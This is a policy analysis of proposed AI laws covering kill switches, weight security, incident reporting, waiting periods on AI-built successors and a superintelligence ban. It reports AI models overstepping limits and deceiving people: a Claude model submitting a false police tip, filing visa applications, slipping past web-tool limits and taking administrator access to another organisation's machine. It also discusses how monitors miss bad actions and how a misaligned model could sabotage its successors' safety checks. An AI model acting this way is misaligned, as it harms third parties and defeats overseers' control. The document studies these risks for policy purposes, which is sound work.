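An order to stop a model is useless if the company can't carry it out. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write the rules. It would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. These could matter a great deal if hospitals or power companies depended on the model.

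The bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company offered them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. At the chip prices used earlier, $100 million pays for a training run of about 5 × 10²⁵ to 7 × 10²⁵ operations, so the bill could cover some models below the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a "covered incident," once it had consulted the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. Such incidents include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider and would get an answer within five days, but it would have to obey in the meantime. Ignoring an order could cost $20 million a day.

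In one way, this power is easier to use than section 8, because officials would not have to predict a catastrophe. A model that had hidden its actions from a monitor could qualify even if it had done no damage. But officials could act only after something had gone wrong, and the bill would give companies 15 days to report it, compared with 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act.

The bill would also probably not have covered the attack that inspired it. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began inside a test of an unreleased model. Someone could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents escaped, but lawmakers shouldn't leave this for a court to decide. They could limit the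 exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test environment, and extend the bill to internal models.

A kill switch works only on servers that the company controls, so it can't shut down copies run elsewhere from stolen or published weights. A developer that only published weights and sold no hosted service would fall outside the bill. A FRONTIER Act order could stop a developer from distributing more copies, and it would also bind people who knew about the order and acted together with the developer. But it would be hard to use against thousands of strangers who had already downloaded the model. This is a strong argument for requiring developers to get approval before they release at least the most dangerous open-weight models.

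### Would officials use these powers well?

The June directive is a good reason to worry about abuse. An official who can halt a company's main product can also use the threat to punish the company or help a competitor. The FRONTIER Act would offer some protection by requiring the Secretary to give reasons for an order, state what would end it, and send it to Congress within three days. But the Secretary would only have to consult the department's AI security chief and could ignore that advice. A company could also spend up to 45 days under an order before a court could consider whether the evidence justified it.

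Anthropic's draft would solve this by requiring a judge's approval before an order takes effect. That might add little delay in an obvious emergency, since American judges can issue temporary orders within hours, but it could add much more when the evidence is technical and disputed. Anthropic also has an interest in making itself harder to shut down. A better compromise would let an order take effect immediately and require a judge to confirm it within a week.

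Officials might also never use the power. In September 2026, Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. A commerce secretary under a president with that view might ignore a real warning, and the FRONTIER Act provides only that the Secretary "may" issue an order. Congress could require the Secretary to make a written decision within a few days of every IVO referral and send a copy to the relevant committees.

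Approval would also delay useful models. A 60-day NSA review would last more than twice as long as the 27 days between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and its release. Some delays could make people less safe, since defenders use the same models to find and fix flaws in their software. Regulators could reduce this risk by giving trusted defenders access during the review, as Anthropic did when it first offered Mythos Preview to selected companies. If developers can keep working on the next model during a review, each release would be delayed by up to 60 days, but the delays wouldn't accumulate.

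A lack of expertise may be the hardest problem. Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The NSA knows a lot about cyberattacks but has less obvious expertise in biology or in why models misbehave. Even AISI, which specializes in testing AI, took up to three days to notice what Mythos 5 was doing.

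Putting the burden of proof on developers would help, because judging someone else's evidence takes fewer experts than producing it. The government would still need enough staff to repeat the most important tests, and a legal right of access to developers' models, staff and records. AISI has no such right and tests models under voluntary agreements with the companies that build them.

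## What would rules on security, internal use and incident reporting prevent?

An order to halt a model works only if the developer still controls every copy and officials know that something is wrong. Security rules are meant to help developers keep that control, and duties on internal use and incident reporting are meant to ensure that officials learn of problems early.

### Stolen weights

Developers make a dangerous model safer to sell by training it to refuse harmful requests and by running separate software on their own servers that screens conversations and closes suspicious accounts. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the screening software, and can remove most of the refusals with a short round of fine-tuning. Audits, approvals and emergency orders don't help either, because they bind only the developer.

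Stealing and running a model doesn't take much equipment. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits in the memory of one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Copying it over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. If the developer's hardware limited outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, copying would take 93 days, which would give the security team a good chance of noticing.

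The usual scale for this kind of security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues. The scale grades developers by the strongest attacker they could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's rough budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker making a moderate effort | $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang, or an employee | $1 million |
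| 4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | $10 million |
| 5 | The same agency on a top-priority operation | $1 billion |

The lower levels mostly require ordinary good practice. Higher levels require a developer to keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them, watch for disloyal staff and keep the weights encrypted even while the model is running. Level 5 adds completely isolated networks and physical limits on outgoing data. Nevo and colleagues doubted that a company could reach Level 5 without help from national security agencies.

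Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) illustrates current practice. In April 2026 the company decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because well-resourced attackers had reason to steal Mythos. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It now also worries that its own models could hack their way out of its systems. These steps are sensible, but outsiders can't tell from them which RAND level Anthropic has reached.

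The law is even less specific about security. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act require large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they protect their model weights, but don't specify how strong that protection must be. The EU AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Developers that sign the EU's code must also name the kinds of attacker they intend to stop.

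The Commerce Department could do better by using its power under the FRONTIER Act to set minimum requirements for frameworks. For example, it could require level 3 for every frontier model and level 4 for any model with dangerous cyber or biological capabilities. This would slow researchers down, since strict isolation makes everyday work harder. But security is easier to check than most of what these laws cover, because an auditor can hire skilled attackers and see whether they get in.

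### Models at work inside the company

Developers use their strongest models internally before anyone else can, and some are never released. Anthropic's August risk report disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that the company had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The same report disclosed that the filters had been off for those chats for eleven months.

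An internal agent may also have access that a customer's agent lacks, such as to the company's code, training systems or model weights. If misaligned, it could copy the weights, weaken the software that monitors it, or plant a flaw in the next model's training, all before the release that triggers many legal duties.

SB 53 requires large developers to cover internal use in their frameworks, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The FRONTIER Act has nearly the same rule, except that summaries go to the Commerce Department, which must agree to any other schedule. The EU AI Act is weaker on internal use because its duties mostly apply to models that companies put on the European market.

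A model could go from worrying test results to public release in the three months between summaries. OpenAI, for example, released Astra 27 days after first warning about the model's cyber capabilities. Congress could close this gap by requiring a short notice whenever a developer gives staff or agents broad access to a model that is clearly more capable than its last one.

The FRONTIER Act also doesn't specify what a summary should measure. Anthropic offered one answer in September 2026 with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its figures, as reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, included the following:

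- Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that it could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised.
- About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.
- An automatic monitor screened every action on that platform before it happened. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month.
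- A second system, which reviews work afterwards, flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated checks. About 50 a week reached a human.
- Safety work used about 6% of research computing in a sample week in July, and about 12% of the computing for research driven by AI.

This is much more than most developers disclose, and a regulator would learn a lot from seeing these numbers every quarter. The numbers also show that people do little of the supervision themselves. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that one or two transcripts per 1,000 are flagged, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which humans looked at roughly one in every one or two million.

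But we can't tell from these figures whether the supervision works. One block per 47,000 decisions comes to about 21,000 blocks in August. Suppose every block was justified. If the monitor caught 95% of bad actions, about 1,100 got through. If it caught half, about 21,000 got through, and Anthropic would have published the same number. Telling these cases apart requires planting bad actions and counting how many the monitor misses, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. A law that requires supervision figures should also require the miss rate from such a test.

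The 100% figure also covers only one platform. In August, the month the figure covers, one of Anthropic's test models submitted 19 visa applications to the US State Department. At the end of that month, Anthropic admitted that its monitoring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had usually reviewed only a sample of the transcripts from those evaluations, after they had finished.

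The share of computing used for safety is even harder to interpret. Soni notes in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally, so 6% is a conservative figure. Safety research may also need more people and fewer chips than capability research. A legal minimum for this share would be a mistake, since a company could meet it by running large, useless experiments.

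### What developers must report, and how fast

| Law or bill | What counts | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; theft of weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
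| RAISE Act | Broadly similar to California's | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and code | Deaths and serious harm to health, property, infrastructure or rights; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| FRONTIER Act | Like California's, but theft and loss of control count even if nobody is hurt | The Commerce Department | 72 hours; 24 hours, to law enforcement, if lives are at imminent risk |

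The second column matters more than the last. If a foreign intelligence service secretly copies a developer's weights, SB 53 doesn't require the developer to report it until someone is hurt, which may be months later. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report the theft itself. Software companies could then rush to fix flaws that the stolen model might find, and other developers could check whether the same thieves had broken into their systems.

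With a 72-hour deadline, early reports will contain mistakes. The U.S. House of Representatives text handles this reasonably well by letting developers amend their reports and keeping them confidential, but it never defines "loss of control." In its July 30 disclosure of three attacks on real systems, Anthropic stressed that Claude had not tried to escape its test environment, and a company could use the same argument to avoid filing a report. The bill could settle this by counting any case in which a model enters an outside system without authorization as loss of control.

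### Testing the deadlines

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four kinds of misbehaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Anthropic described the real-world effects as minimal.

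In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model submitted a tip claiming that someone remembered seeing a person who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators.

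Claude sent the tip on July 18. Anthropic found it on September 28 and told the police on October 8, after finishing its technical checks, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

None of the deadlines in the table would have changed this, because a false tip that hurts nobody isn't a reportable incident under any of those texts. Even if it had been, the effect would have been small:

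- A 72-hour deadline would have expired on October 1, a week before Anthropic told the police.
- A 15-day deadline would have expired on October 13, by which time they already knew.

Anthropic noticed nothing for the first 72 of the 82 days between the tip and the call to the police. Other incidents were also disclosed weeks or months after they happened. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reported that Anthropic told the State Department about the 19 August visa applications on 8 October, along with one from May. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 took administrator access to another organization's machine and viewed someone's personal information. The public learned of it in September, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*.

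So a reporting deadline needs a monitoring duty. Without one, a deadline that starts when a company learns the facts gives the company a reason not to look hard. If developers had been required to review every test run with internet access within seven days and report problems within another three, the police could have heard by July 28, though an automated reviewer might still have missed the tip, which looked like harmless sample text. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar asked whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic before July 23, and who was responsible for reading the logs. Anthropic's reply to an earlier letter had not answered the first question.

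Developers should also have to tell the victim of an incident. The FRONTIER Act's reports go to the Commerce Department, which might not have alerted the Philadelphia police.

The White House reacted faster than Congress. On the day of Anthropic's report, a White House task force declared that AI companies must disclose and fix security incidents involving their models (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The task force named no penalties or means of enforcement, so the statement's effect depends on whether companies fear displeasing the administration.

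### Near misses

A crash showed the aviation industry the value of sharing reports of near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misread an unclear approach instruction. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

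The US government responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has now collected about two million reports. It works because it protects the people who report. Reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone and removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

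The FRONTIER Act would keep incident reports confidential, but they would go to the same department that could issue an emergency order, and the Act's definition of an incident leaves out most near misses. Other companies would learn very little, because the department would publish only anonymized totals, once a year, starting in 2028. A separate body would be more useful if it collected minor incidents, protected honest reporters from fines and sent warnings to every developer within days. This protection should exclude serious events, as it does in aviation, or companies could use it to excuse negligence.

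The summer of 2026 gave some evidence that sharing incident information works for AI too. Anthropic began its own search in July because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and it found four attacks by Claude models, the oldest from January. With a reporting system, the company that first found the problem might have warned the others without a public scandal. OpenAI has since promised to publish regular reports on unexpected model behaviour, starting with six in September. Few governments are organized to share such information. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for incident reporting and near-miss sharing.

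### When a company stays silent

In early 2023 a hacker broke into an internal OpenAI forum and stole details about the company's technology. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's leaders had told the staff but not the public or the FBI. The hacker took no model weights, so even the FRONTIER Act wouldn't have required a report. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, warned its board that security was too weak to stop foreign spies. OpenAI later fired him. He has said the warning was part of the reason, which OpenAI denies.

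Whistleblower rules are meant for situations like this, in which the company knows about a problem and an employee thinks outsiders should know too. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees who tell the authorities or a manager about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed of their response.

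The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who came across evidence of a theft might not qualify. Contractors would not qualify either, though they may have been the people best placed to notice that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would cover contractors and stop companies from removing the protection by contract.

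The reporting section of the FRONTIER Act would let anyone, including an employee, report a critical safety incident confidentially. The Commerce Department would have to review every report from a developer, but it "may" review one from a member of the public. An employee who risks a career to send a warning should know that someone will read it, and requiring this would cost very little.

Whistleblowers can't report what nobody has noticed, so they would not have helped with the Philadelphia tip. They might have helped with the warning signs at OpenAI in late May, but only if an employee had understood how serious those signs were.

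### Responding together

Even if a developer reports within 72 hours that someone has stolen its best model, it isn't clear what anyone would do next. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and barely address how companies, governments, cloud providers and power grid operators should respond together when prevention fails. The main provision that depends on other companies lets a developer lower its safeguards after a competitor has done so, which does nothing to prepare for a crisis.

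Companies prepare too little for a crisis, partly because each pays for its own preparations while everyone benefits. Uncertainty makes the problem worse. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. When they didn't know exactly where the danger point was, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate.

Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself to outside servers but can't improve itself further. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts in the plans. For example, they could discover before a theft that two cloud companies each assumed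 the other would search for a stolen model. A company that failed to act as promised might forfeit a bond.

Nobody has tried this for AI, and the plans could easily become vague, as safety frameworks did. A real crisis might also match none of the scenarios. Drills would help with both problems, since a vague plan quickly fails when people have to follow it. The first drill could usefully simulate a theft of model weights, because the company that lost the model can do almost nothing about it alone.

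## Would a waiting period before AI builds its successor lower the risk?

Audits, emergency orders and incident reports deal with models that already exist. They will work less well if each model helps to build a better one before anyone has properly examined it. A waiting period would make a company delay using a new model to develop the next one.

### How far AI is building AI

Developers use their models to write code, run experiments and prepare training data. A better model does this work faster, so the next model arrives sooner and speeds up the work again. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. Amodei treats it as a matter of degree. In the mundane case, companies use AI to filter data and make their chips more efficient, as they have for years. In the extreme case, a model would build its successor with no human involvement, and the successor would do the same. Amodei thinks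 AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

A flaw could pass from one model to the next before anyone noticed. A model that secretly pursued the wrong goal might even train its successor to share it.

By late 2026 AI was doing much of the work of building AI, though people still directed it. Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as between 2021 and 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, Scientific American reported, and by August Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development. Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that his company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

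Eight times as much code produces less than eight times as much progress, because researchers still have to wait for experiments and training runs. METR's estimate for Anthropic was closer to a doubling. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, sees a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without people by the end of 2028, according to the Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept that research is moving towards full automation, but find it less clear how much this will speed up AI or how dangerous it will be.

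### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's trial

In September, Amodei argued that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from models that weak. He thought this had changed, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

His November essay proposed a law requiring a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Safety research could go ahead in the meantime. The government could also stop a company from training or using a model that had passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

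Anthropic is trying a shorter wait. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though it can still use it for safety and security work. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that the delay helped the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported that more than 100 further employees were due to move to safety and security work.

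Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. It adds that Anthropic had disclosed the delay as a risk to investors in its October filing to sell shares. The disclosure is a reason to believe the delay was real, since a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. But the company still decides when the delay ends, and the essay doesn't mention anyone checking the 14 days.

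### How much a wait slows the loop

The number of model generations a year is about 365 ÷ (development time + wait), with both measured in days. If development took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 14-day wait 26. The table assumes that a company does all its research with its newest model and stops that research during the wait.

| Wait | Generations a year if each takes 120 days | If each takes 30 days | If each takes no time |
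|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 12.2 | No limit |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 8.3 | 26 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 4.1 | 6 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 3.0 | 4 |

A wait therefore has more effect as development speeds up. A 14-day wait cuts the number of model generations by about a tenth if each takes 120 days to develop, and by about a third if each takes 30 days. This fits Amodei's comparison of the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control.

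But the slowdown would be smaller than the table shows, because researchers would keep working with the previous model during the wait. If the new model makes research 1.3 times as fast, 90 days of work with the old model would take 69 days with the new one. A 90-day wait therefore delays research by 21 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by three. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the 90-day wait delays it by 45 days.

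A waiting period also doesn't limit how much each generation improves. Four generations that each made research 1.5 times as fast would together make it about five times as fast, while four that each doubled its speed would make it 16 times as fast.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a computer model to estimate the total effect. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. The estimates below are medians with wide uncertainty.

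| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The first row generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. Even so, the legal wait would provide less than half of the "extra year or two" that Amodei wanted in September. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic kept doing research while it postponed the training run. Amodei called the same delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a delay can erase much of a company's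 lead while barely changing when the technology arrives.

### What happens during the wait

A short wait could still lower the risk if someone used it to find problems. METR's investigation of research at Anthropic took 78 days, so a similar study would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. A 14-day wait allows little more than some quick tests.

The wait would also make other duties more effective. If AI could build its successor extremely quickly, a company with a 14-day wait could go through six generations between two of the FRONTIER Act's quarterly summaries of internal use, while a 90-day wait would allow about one.

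However, a waiting period doesn't require anyone to do anything during that time, so a company could leave the new model idle for 90 days and then use it untested. Congress could prevent this by requiring outside evaluators to report before the wait ends, and by extending the wait automatically if they haven't received the access they need.

Under the exemption for safety work, the newest and least understood model could write the tests and monitoring software for its successors during the wait. If it were misaligned, it could do some of the worst damage through this work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, say that one advantage of restricting research to older models is that it would delay AI's ability to sabotage research or align the next model to itself. A broad safety exemption gives up part of that advantage. A safer rule would let people study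 the new model from the first day, but let the model work on safety systems only after it had passed basic tests.

### What counts as a new model

Amodei's wait would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", and a company could avoid it by improving its models in small steps. If only a gain of 10% or more on some measure of capability triggered the wait, ten steps of 5% each would add 63% without triggering it. Companies already do something close to this. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

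The simplest fix comes from *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026). In one version, a company could do AI research only with models no more capable than those it had trained a set number of months before. With a three-month lag, today's research model could be no more capable than the company's best model from three months ago, regardless of the number of steps in between.

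The restriction should cover every saved version of the model from the moment that version exceeds the permitted capability. If the waiting period started only when training ended, a company could use an unfinished version for research while training continued.

The waiting period should also restrict customers' use of the model for AI research. If Anthropic released a model publicly during its own 14-day wait, another company could use it for that research straight away. Elifland and romeo distinguish lags that cover only internal use from those that also cover outside use. A law would need the second kind, at least for other frontier developers, or companies would use one another's newest models.

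### How an auditor could detect violations

An auditor would need to know which models had worked on which research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies log everything they do with their computing power. Each entry for internal model use would show which model ran, when, on which chips and through which account, and would link to any AI research job the model had started. An auditor could then search for research jobs that led back to a restricted model.

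Dean and Larsen designed the logs mainly to measure how companies divide their computing power. They think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. But a small error matters more for a waiting period, because a researcher could get a better training method from the new model in one afternoon, using almost no computing power, and then type the code by hand. Companies could also rent computers that the logs don't cover. The logs would probably catch thousands of agents working on research, which is the use that speeds up the loop most, but not every useful conversation.

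Telling safety work from capability work is harder. Teaching a model not to cheat on programming tasks makes it both more honest and better at programming. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. That would close a loophole, but it would also ban some valuable alignment research during the period meant for it.

Lifland and colleagues proposed a way around this for a related rule that would reserve computing power for safety research. Companies would publish nearly all the code and results from that research, so they would gain little by disguising capability research as safety work. For a waiting period, Congress could also allow research that benefits both safety and capability, as long as companies didn't use the results in a new model until the wait ended. Security research would need an exception to the publication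 requirement, since the details could help attackers.

Random checks would also help. Dean and Larsen propose that companies describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen non-capability projects in each disclosure, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If disguised capability research used 10% of the computing power for exempt work, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project. At 2%, the chance would be 45%. The auditor would still have to recognize the project as capability research.

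### Blocking models when safeguards fall behind

A fixed waiting period would be the same for a well-protected model and a badly protected one. Amodei's capability thresholds would distinguish between them, but someone would have to decide where to set the thresholds and whether the safeguards are good enough.

Pachocki proposes that companies agree on common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and pass each one only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. But pretraining loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, as the comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3 showed.

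Kaplan also warned that such a limit could lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can train a model to maximize its score rather than achieve the intended goal. IT之家 reported that his alternatives include a delay before a company uses a frontier model to develop the next one.

Lifland makes the more basic objection that nobody can yet assess these risks well enough to avoid disputed judgments about which models to block. The disagreement over Claude Mythos 5.2 and Anthropic's threshold for accelerating AI research supports his view. If experts with inside information disagree, a regulator will struggle to defend its decision in court.

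Lifland still wants the government to have the power, because the alternative is trusting companies to judge themselves. But for now he would rely more on capping the share of computing power that companies use to make models more capable. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely rapid AI progress, by about a year. Elifland and romeo consider caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both. A cap slows progress immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later, when newer models contribute more to research.

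These estimates all come from people at the same organization and depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI research works, so the comparison between the measures is more reliable than the exact number of months. The argument for a fixed rule is still convincing, because an official can enforce a 90-day minimum without proving that a particular model is dangerous, and can use the blocking power for the worst cases.

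### Are the proposed waits too short?

Some AI safety experts told Common Dreams that Amodei's proposal would not stop the most dangerous advances. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. He and his colleagues suggested in August that companies do AI research only with models that had finished training about nine months earlier. If the wait were the only delay, this would allow about 1.3 generations of models a year, compared with four under a 90-day wait.

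A nine-month rule would leave much more time for outside checks, but it would delay useful products and give companies more reason to evade it. Amodei's proposal lets an agency lengthen the wait, so Congress could start with 90 days and see whether evaluators finish their work in time. The agency would have to act early, though. If development sped up sharply, companies could build two more generations of AI while the agency spent six months deciding, even with a 90-day wait.

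### Would cautious developers lose ground?

If only one company waits, its rivals gain an advantage. In the table above, at 30 days per model, a company with a 14-day wait builds about eight generations a year, and a rival with no wait builds about 12. This is a good argument for a legal duty, which would bind every American frontier developer equally.

A waiting period would not bind Chinese companies. President Trump has rejected a slowdown because he thinks China would catch up, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. If a 90-day wait delayed American companies by 3.5 to 5 months and Chinese companies didn't slow down, the American lead of 6 to 7 months would shrink to between 1 and 3.5 months.

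China probably would slow down, however, because its companies learn from American models and methods. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. It concludes that restricting how American companies use AI in research would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. Parrack (2026) adds in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI does more of the research, that computing power can do the work of more researchers. Both arguments depend on the United States keeping its advantage in chips, which is partly why Amodei wants tighter export controls alongside the wait.

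Other critics worry about competition within the United States. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, argues that regulating companies with "armies of lawyers" lets them write the rules and keep others out. He also objects that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who would have power over AI. Tech Trenches similarly argues that a company that has just sold $81 billion of shares can afford testing, evaluators and a long wait more easily than a newcomer.

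A waiting period need not favour large companies. If it applied only to models more capable than any that had already completed a wait, a startup catching up with the leaders would not have to wait. The startup's model might still have dangerous flaws, so it should face the same safety tests. A fixed wait also gives officials less room for favouritism than a power to block individual models. Congress could limit abuse further by making the agency publish its reasons for any extension and by letting companies challenge the extension quickly in court.

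## Would a pause or a ban on superintelligence lower the risk further?

A waiting period delays the use of new models in research but lets companies train them. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would stop companies from training the most advanced models until new rules were ready. It would also permanently outlaw superintelligence.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

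*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a ban on building or deploying superintelligence. A system would count as superintelligence if it beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The sponsors narrowed the first test before they introduced the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as Sanders and Casar proposed it on September 3, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. By September 23, a system had to exceed human performance across most domains, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The earlier wording might have outlawed models already on sale, which match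 skilled people at programming, mathematics and much office work.

The newer wording is still hard to apply. A model might beat the average adult at 80 tasks out of 100 but the best specialist at only 30, and a court would have to decide which comparison counts. The test about destroying humanity is even harder to apply, because a direct trial would be too dangerous to run.

Casar also pointed to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These characteristics include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Read literally, the ban might cover existing models, since Claude Mythos 5 invented people to pressure a software maintainer in July, which surely counts as deceiving humans.

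The temporary pause is much easier to define. It would start immediately and cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold every year. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy unreleased ones, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

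The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had set the required safety rules. A company would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit a plan before development and get approval before release.

This way of ending the pause has little to do with whether advanced AI has become safer. A president who opposed the law could staff the department quickly and issue weak rules, while one who wanted a longer pause could leave posts empty. Congress could reduce both risks by specifying in the law what the rules must require, such as independent tests of containment, and by setting a date on which it must vote on whether to extend the pause.

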